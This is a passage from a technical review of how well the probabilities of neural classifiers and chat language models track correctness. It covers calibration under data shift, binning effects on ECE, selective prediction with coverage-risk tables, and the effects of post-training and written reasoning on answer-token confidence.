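Calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration on other data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at five levels of severity. They also randomly replaced some of the features in a dataset for predicting clicks on online advertisements. They compared ordinary networks with several alternatives, including ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table shows how ECE varied across the altered versions of each dataset.

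| Data and model | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, one network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, one network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Ad clicks, ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, a single network's ECE was at least 0.288. Every method, including temperature scaling fitted on clean data, became less reliable as the corruption grew more severe. Ensembles reduced this loss of reliability on images but did not lower ECE on advertisements. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original, so extra parameters alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage.

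Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a top-1 probability of 0.9 or more were right. The classifiers could not be right about sequences from the unfamiliar classes, yet they gave many of them a high top-1 probability.

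Minderer and colleagues found that the ECE of some later architectures, ViT and MLP-Mixer, rose more slowly as corruption increased. In most families, the larger models were better calibrated on corrupted images, the reverse of the pattern on clean images. The two studies seem to disagree about whether good calibration on familiar data carries over to shifted data, but they compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on the same architecture and found that it usually did not carry over. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that those best calibrated on ImageNet were also best calibrated on its natural variations.

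### High confidence far from the training data

For a common class of networks, there is a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on very unusual inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside any one region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

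$$f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits grow or shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, and one class, $k^*$, grows fastest. Its probability is

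$$\hat p(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_k-a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x$ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks towards 0 as $\alpha$ grows, and the top-1 probability approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same weights $v_k$ within a region, and it covers almost every direction. The top-1 probability still approaches 1 if the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, but $\alpha$ must be larger to reach the same probability.

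Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test images within the valid range, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability of 99.9%, which typically took a factor of about 8. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a top-1 probability above 0.95. Scaling may also be why the brightened photograph mentioned earlier received a higher probability.

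Ordinary images from other datasets had a similar but weaker effect. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean top-1 probability of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100. None of the house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to a class the network had learned, so its accuracy on them was zero despite these probabilities.

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to give equal probabilities to every class on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The network's mean top-1 probability fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Training on noise seems to help least with unfamiliar images that resemble the training images.

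### How the number of bins changes the result

ECE is an estimate, and the number of bins can raise or lower it. Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a probability of 0.81 and are right 71% of the time, and the other half have 0.89 and are right 99% of the time. Every probability is off by 0.10, but confidence and accuracy both average 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE.

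Narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers probabilities very close to 0.7. With all the answers in one bin, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.01. With the answers split into 100 bins of ten, the ECE would be about 0.11, because the share of correct answers varies much more by chance in a group of ten than in a group of 1,000.

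The second bias is a particular problem when comparing models, because it depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derived it for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Write $A$ for whether an answer is right (1 or 0), $C$ for its top-1 probability and $n_i$ for the number of answers in the bin. The estimate of the squared gap is then too high on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\big(\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(C)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,C)\big)$$

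Above an accuracy of 50%, a more accurate model has a smaller $\text{Var}(A)$, so chance inflates its measured calibration error less. Among BiT models after temperature scaling, changing the number of bins reversed whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

Published ECE values are therefore hard to compare. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Minderer and colleagues also checked their main results against the log-likelihood and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), which need no bins, and found that the model families compared in much the same way.

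### Averaging over classes

Even an ECE measured without sampling error can hide large errors, because it pools answers that name different classes. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, a model assigns every patient a diagnosis with probability 0.6. For half of the patients the diagnosis is disease 1, which is right 20% of the time. For the other half it is disease 2, which is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, yet the probability is off by 0.4 for every patient.

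Gupta and Ramdas propose top-label calibration, which requires the probabilities to match observed frequencies separately for each predicted class. The corresponding ECE measures the gap within each class before averaging. In this example it is 0.4. Apart from estimation error, it is never lower than the ordinary ECE, and for the four networks they tested on CIFAR-10 it was often two to three times as high.

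Some of that increase may be noise, because separating ten classes leaves fewer answers in each group. For their ResNet-50, the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but its accuracy was about 0.9 for one predicted class and about 0.2 for another. Only about 800 of the 10,000 test images had a top-1 probability below 0.9, spread over several bins and ten classes, so some of these accuracies must be based on only a few images. The top bin gives firmer evidence, with a gap of about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one class, which accounted for roughly 8% of all test images.

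### When people disagree about the label

Measuring calibration assumes that each input has one right answer. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that on tasks such as detecting hate speech or emotion, reasonable people choose different labels. A probability of 0.6 might then mean that the model has a 60% chance of being right, or that 60% of people would choose that label.

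The two readings can give the same model very different scores. Suppose that 60% of annotators call each comment in a set offensive, and the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 every time. If the dataset records the majority's label, the model is always right and its ECE is 0.4, which makes it look badly underconfident. If the dataset records the label of one randomly chosen annotator, the model is right 60% of the time and its ECE is about zero.

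A model can also have a low ECE without capturing the disagreement. Suppose people unanimously call 60% of the comments in a set offensive and the rest harmless. A model that gave every comment a 0.6 probability of being offensive would have an ECE of zero, although people agreed on every comment. Distinguishing this case from real disagreement requires several labels per input, and most language datasets record only one. Baan and colleagues note that a dataset's creators can avoid the ambiguity by giving annotators guidelines that prescribe a single answer, in which case a probability of 0.6 can only describe the model's chance of being right.

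## Are high-probability answers right more often than low-probability ones?

In most tests, high-probability answers are right more often than low-probability ones, even when a model's probabilities are far too high on average. Whether the difference is large enough to use for selecting answers depends mainly on how many of the highest-probability answers are wrong, which varies widely between models.

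### Coverage and risk

Selective prediction means returning an answer only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise declining to answer or referring the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with top-1 probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and the answers at 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 are wrong.

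| Threshold | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

The AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but going from 0.75 to 0.88 raises it, because the higher threshold removes two right answers and keeps a wrong answer with a probability of 0.90.

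Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe an 18-layer ResNet that gets about 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. On the 80% of images with the highest top-1 probabilities, it gets only about 0.5% wrong.

### Early evidence from classifiers

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made top-1 probability the standard baseline for detecting errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the probabilities of each classifier's right answers with those of its wrong answers.

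| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean top-1 probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

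Misread digits had an average probability of 0.86, which seems high on its own, but the ranking still worked because most right answers scored even higher. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale for AUROC, which they call debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is poor or a failure.

When errors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC still produces many false alarms. On the digits, about 48% of flagged answers were wrong, averaged across thresholds. Flagging at random would have given 1.7%.

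### Why it works better than critics expected

Top-1 probability is often a good way to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though Hein and colleagues' proof that it approaches 1 far from the training data suggests it should be useless for this. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) tries to explain why it works.

Their explanation concerns the network's last layer. The network first turns an image into a list of feature values, $z$, and then computes each class's logit by multiplying $z$ by that class's weights. The logit is large if $z$ is long (the features are strong) and points in the same direction as the weights (the combination of features is typical of the class). In trained networks, the weights of the different classes have similar lengths and point in evenly spread directions. If we treat the spread as perfect and set the weights' length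 to 1, the top-1 probability with $K$ classes is roughly

$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and the nearest class's weights. With ten classes, a feature length of 6 and a perfect match in direction ($\cos\theta = 1$), this gives 0.99. Halving the length lowers it to 0.76, and reducing $\cos\theta$ to 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.81. Unfamiliar images tend to do both, because they rarely contain the features that the network learned to look for, or contain them in odd combinations.

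Pearce and colleagues fixed some of a small network's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digit classes. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the network detected pictures of clothing well only when those weights were evenly spread or were trained too.

They also trained networks on one of five image datasets and tested whether top-1 probability could pick out images from the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.88. They attributed most of the shortfall to unfamiliar images that produced the same last-layer features as familiar ones, so no score computed from that layer could separate them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet mostly didn't have this problem, with a mean AUROC of 0.99 on a different group of datasets.

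These experiments used images from unrelated datasets, so they do not show why ordinary mistakes on familiar images get lower probabilities. The reason may simply be that when an image is near the border between two classes, the model gives both classes similar logits, so the top-1 probability is low and the guess could easily be wrong.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured how well top-1 probability separated right answers from wrong ones in 523 published ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. In psychology studies, people's confidence ratings for their own answers typically have an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.75, although the tasks are different.

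The best classifier, a Vision Transformer, was 99% accurate on the 47% of images with the highest probabilities and 95% accurate on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the worst by AUROC, did not reach 95% on any top fraction of the images. It was more accurate over all images than another Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, but ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% on every top fraction smaller than half. Choosing between those two by overall accuracy would therefore give the wrong model for a system that must keep its error rate below 5%.

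Choosing a model by its calibration is not reliable either. Models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, but the rank correlation was only −0.44, and it varied by type of network. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, so the XCiT models that ranked their answers better tended to be worse calibrated.

Galil and colleagues compared training methods and found that distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's probabilities, improved the ranking most. It helped even when the imitated network ranked its own answers much worse, and they could not explain why.

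### Confident mistakes

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, object that top-1 probability is high by design because it is always the largest probability, even when the answer is wrong. They propose using the probability of the correct class instead, which they call the true class probability. The classifier that gave cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 had a top-1 probability of 0.67, but if the image showed a dog, the true class probability was only 0.24.

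True class probability is the probability a model assigns to the correct class. If it is above 1/2, the model's answer must be right, because no other class can have more. If it is below 1/$K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because some other class has more. Top-1 probability gives no such guarantee, since even an answer at 0.99 can be wrong.

Computing the true class probability requires the correct label, which makes its guarantees less impressive. With two classes, it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the label alone would do the same. Corbière and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the true class probability from the first network's features. This raised AUROC from 0.912 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.859 to 0.872 on CIFAR-100. The weakness behind the objection is real, but the learned replacement removed only a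 little of it.

A classifier can also remain highly confident in some of its mistakes after temperature scaling. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs on photographs from which they had removed all the black cats. After temperature scaling, it showed very little overconfidence on the test photographs it labelled "cat". They then searched those photographs for ones whose label would flip with a smaller change to the pixels than was usual for the classifier's level of confidence.

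The classifier got four times as many of the first 20 photographs selected by the search wrong as its probabilities implied. If every answer had a probability of 0.9, for example, that would mean eight errors instead of two. Random sampling found errors at about the expected rate. Many of the misclassified photographs showed dogs with light fur or on a light background, which fits a classifier trained on cats that were all light-coloured.

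Rescaling the probabilities with a single temperature cannot fix this. With two classes, it keeps the answers in the same order, so a pale dog labelled "cat" at 0.95 still ranks above every real cat that scored lower. With more classes, it can change the order. The classifier looked calibrated because its errors on pale dogs were a small part of the total.

### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

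*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five datasets covering school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag), academic subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande). Each model saw every question in two phrasings and replied with a letter. The score was the top-1 probability at that letter. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

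| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Across all 14, accuracy correlated with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their probabilities should rank answers better but not become better calibrated.

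The first half of that conclusion has stronger support than the second. With 14 models, any correlation weaker than about 0.53 would fail the usual significance test, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in calibration. The AUROC trend also has exceptions. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but SOLAR's probabilities were much less useful for deciding which answers to keep.

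How well probability predicts correctness also depends on the kind of question. The mean AUROC was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other datasets, although the models' accuracy on WinoGrande was about average. Its questions are designed to mislead, which may produce more confident mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo still had an AUROC of 0.78 there.

To show that the ranking is useful, Plaut and colleagues gave each model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −$c$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering gains $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$, or 2/3 for $c = 2$. A calibrated model could answer whenever its top probability exceeds 2/3, but an overconfident one would then answer too often, so they chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions. With $c = 2$, abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's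 score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B's score rose from −112.9 to −2.7, but it would have scored 0 by never answering.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Chatbot users usually see only the text it writes, so they may ask it how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. The researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

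The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, whether or not they were right. Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all nine models. The table shows four of them, each with the token-probability threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The shares kept are calculated from the rates that Bentegeac and colleagues report.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Answers kept | Errors among kept | Errors among rejected |
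|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 72% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 54% | 4% | 41% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 30% | 18% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 54% | 27% | 55% |

With GPT-4o, a doctor who checked only the rejected answers would review 28% of the total and find about a third of those wrong. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than a quarter of the kept answers would still be wrong. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen using the same questions they were tested on. The thresholds were very high, between 0.91 and a value that rounds to 1.00, so someone who kept everything above 0.8 would let through many more errors.

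Here, unlike in the study by Plaut and colleagues, the larger models were better calibrated. The calibration error was over 40% for Phi-3-Mini and below 10% for GPT-4o. Part of this improvement was inevitable because GPT-4o got only 11% of the questions wrong, which left little room for overconfidence.

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Chinese, a language in which the smaller models were weaker. On questions from mainland China's medical exam, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring every token of the reply also made the separation worse. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer letter alone, probably because most of the reply was fixed wording unrelated to the choice.

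### The first token of a short answer

Without answer letters, it is less clear which token to use. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the first token that carries content, after any opening such as "Answer:". If someone asks who wrote *Hamlet*, that token usually commits the model to a name. Their score is based on entropy instead of the top-1 probability itself. They take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

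$$\varphi = 1-\frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The mean AUROC was 0.82 for the first-token score and 0.70 for stated confidence. A third method, which needs more compute because it samples ten more answers and measures how many agree in meaning with the original, scored 0.79. The first-token score was significantly better than this method in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the other differences could be due to chance. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.02 on average.

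The models were right 24% of the time on PopQA and 59% on TriviaQA, but AUROC was higher on PopQA (0.88 versus 0.76). A dataset with higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily have a higher AUROC, though more accurate models may rank their answers better.

Gabriel and Wang warn that the score will miss falsehoods that a model gives a high probability. It could also miss uncertainty that appears later in the answer, such as when two candidates share a first name.

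### How large must the AUROC be?

The answer depends on the model's accuracy and on the error rate the user will accept. Write $a$ for accuracy, $T$ for the share of right answers that the threshold keeps and $F$ for the share of wrong answers that it keeps. To hold the selective risk at $r$ or below, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{F}{T}\le\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a model with 80% accuracy and a limit of 5% errors, the right-hand side is 0.21, so a threshold that keeps half of the right answers can keep at most about a tenth of the wrong ones. With a 1% limit, it can keep only about 2% of the wrong ones.

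Calculating coverage from an AUROC requires assuming a distribution for the scores. The table shows the largest coverage that meets each limit if the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| AUROC | 80% accuracy, 5% errors | 80% accuracy, 1% errors | 60% accuracy, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 38% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 12% | 19% |
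| 0.90 | 68% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 53% | 50% |

A model with 80% accuracy needs an AUROC of about 0.85 to answer at least half of the questions with an error rate of at most 5%, and about 0.95 if the limit is 1%. An AUROC of 0.70, which is fair on the rough scale above, is nearly useless for either limit. Ranking is unnecessary if the model already meets the limit when it answers every question.

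Llama 3.1 70B fits the table well. It had an accuracy of about 79% on the medical exam and an AUROC of 0.84, and it kept 54% of its answers with a 4% error rate. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an exception. The bell curves imply that a high enough threshold can meet any error limit while still keeping some answers, but this classifier's error rate never fell below 5% because too many of its most confident answers were wrong.

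The user therefore has to measure the error rate among answers above the chosen threshold, using labelled questions that weren't used to choose it. Plaut and colleagues found a helpful threshold with 20 questions, but confirming a low error rate takes many more. Even if every kept answer is right, it takes about 60 to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

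## What do post-training and written-out reasoning do to the answer's probability?

Post-training and written-out reasoning both usually make the answer's probability less trustworthy. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is often well calibrated on short answers. Post-training turns it into an assistant through worked examples and reinforcement learning, and tends to make it overconfident. When a post-trained model writes out its reasoning first, the answer token often has a probability near 1, whether or not the answer is right.

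### Why training on text favours calibration

A base model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, using the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, also called log loss. Suppose there are two options, the first is right with probability $q$, and the model gives it a probability of $p$. The expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. If a model gives 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673.

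In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that training should remove such errors, because correcting them is an easy way to lower the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its top answer's probability, based only on that probability, would lower its loss. They do not prove that real models reach this point, but assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

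Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about whole texts. Take every text to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is still 1. Write $\hat p(A)$ for the model's total probability on these texts and $p(A)$ for their share of the training distribution. At $s=1$ the slope of the loss is

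$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

If the two differ, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training should bring them together. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold, and a model that meets it can still make many mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

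Many image classifiers are overconfident even though they minimize the same loss as language models. Nakkiran and colleagues think the difference comes from when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out data rises, while developers of classifiers often train past that point to reduce the error rate, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

### Early tests on lettered questions

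Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They labelled each possible answer with a letter and measured the probability the model gave to each letter. Without letters, a model might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so neither probability alone would measure its confidence in the answer.

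In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues developed P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. This scores the whole answer using the probability of a single token, however long or oddly phrased the answer is.

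P(True) was poorly calibrated without solved examples in the prompt, and typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. The largest model's answers were right much more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

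OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training widely known. Its two calibration plots, for a subset of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, show that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy but the post-trained model's did not. The plots include the probabilities of all four options, so they do not isolate the top-1 probability.

The damage was worse in some chat models than in others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

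### What a reward for correctness does

Reinforcement learning replaces the log loss with a reward. Take the two options again, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks the first option with probability $p$ earns, on average,

$$R(p)=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The expected reward is linear in $p$, so it is highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$. With $q=0.7$, the calibrated $p=0.7$ gives an expected reward of 0.58, while $p=1$ gives 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of the more likely option towards 1, even if that option is only slightly more likely. Real post-training often rewards what people prefer instead of what is correct, but those rewards do not favour true probabilities either.

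Kalai and colleagues point out that benchmarks create the same incentive. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help a model's score.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect of post-training on six recent open models, using MMLU questions without written reasoning. They tested each base model, its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained version in the chat format that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. All figures are percentages.

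| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Error rate, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

Post-training raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. A model's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate, and the last two columns show how close each model came to that limit. The Gemma models almost reached it, so they must have been nearly certain of every answer. Llama 3.1 70B's overconfidence was only about half its error rate.

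Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they pooled the probabilities of all four options, but the 42% ECE reported for Gemma 3 4B probably describes the top option alone. With pooling, a model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of only 21%. Most of the reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions. With so few, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 5%, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than these figures suggest.

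The calibration of P(True) also got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about each of the four options in turn, and Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 2.1% for the base model to 65.5% in the chat format. Only one option in four is right, so the chat version must have rated almost every option as true. The base model's 2.1% is less impressive than it seems, because its Brier score of 0.188 is what a model would get by giving every option a probability of 0.25.

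Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the chat format to put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. Kadavath and colleagues could not run this test because their models had no marker to show who had written an answer. P(True) was 16 points higher, on average, when the answer was in the assistant's message and so appeared to be the model's own. Moving it to the user's message lowered ECE by about 10 points.

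Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning only on worked examples, which still uses log loss, left calibration fairly close to the base model's. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration much worse.

Miscalibration from post-training is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could correct.

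### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning complicates matters because a model can reach different answers on different attempts. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning that the model might write about question $x$, its overall probability of answering $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The answer token's probability is conditional on the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose the model's reasoning concludes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model always writes the letter it has just argued for. The answer token then has a probability near 1 every time, although the model's overall probability of answering A is 0.6.

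Nakkiran and colleagues measured the overall probability by sampling 50 responses to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and their calibration did not improve with accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

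Letting a base model reason before answering made it underconfident on mathematics. If 60% of the attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is nearly always right, but its share of the attempts is 0.6. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but overconfident on a harder set.

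Their explanation is that a model can correct its overall confidence during training only if it can predict its likely answers before it starts writing. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city but usually not when it requires a long calculation, which is why the model writes the calculation out. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted well.

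### Supervised training and reinforcement learning compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) looked at the answer token itself in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and on labelling messages "Safe" or "Unsafe".

Each model trained on 500 examples in one of two ways. In supervised training, it learned to give the correct option immediately, with the usual log loss. In reinforcement learning, it wrote up to 256 tokens for each attempt, including its reasoning, and earned a reward of 1 if the final option was correct and 0 otherwise. The results for CommonsenseQA, one of the multiple-choice sets, are in percent:

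| Model | Accuracy: start | Supervised | Reinforcement | ECE: start | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.0 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 21.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

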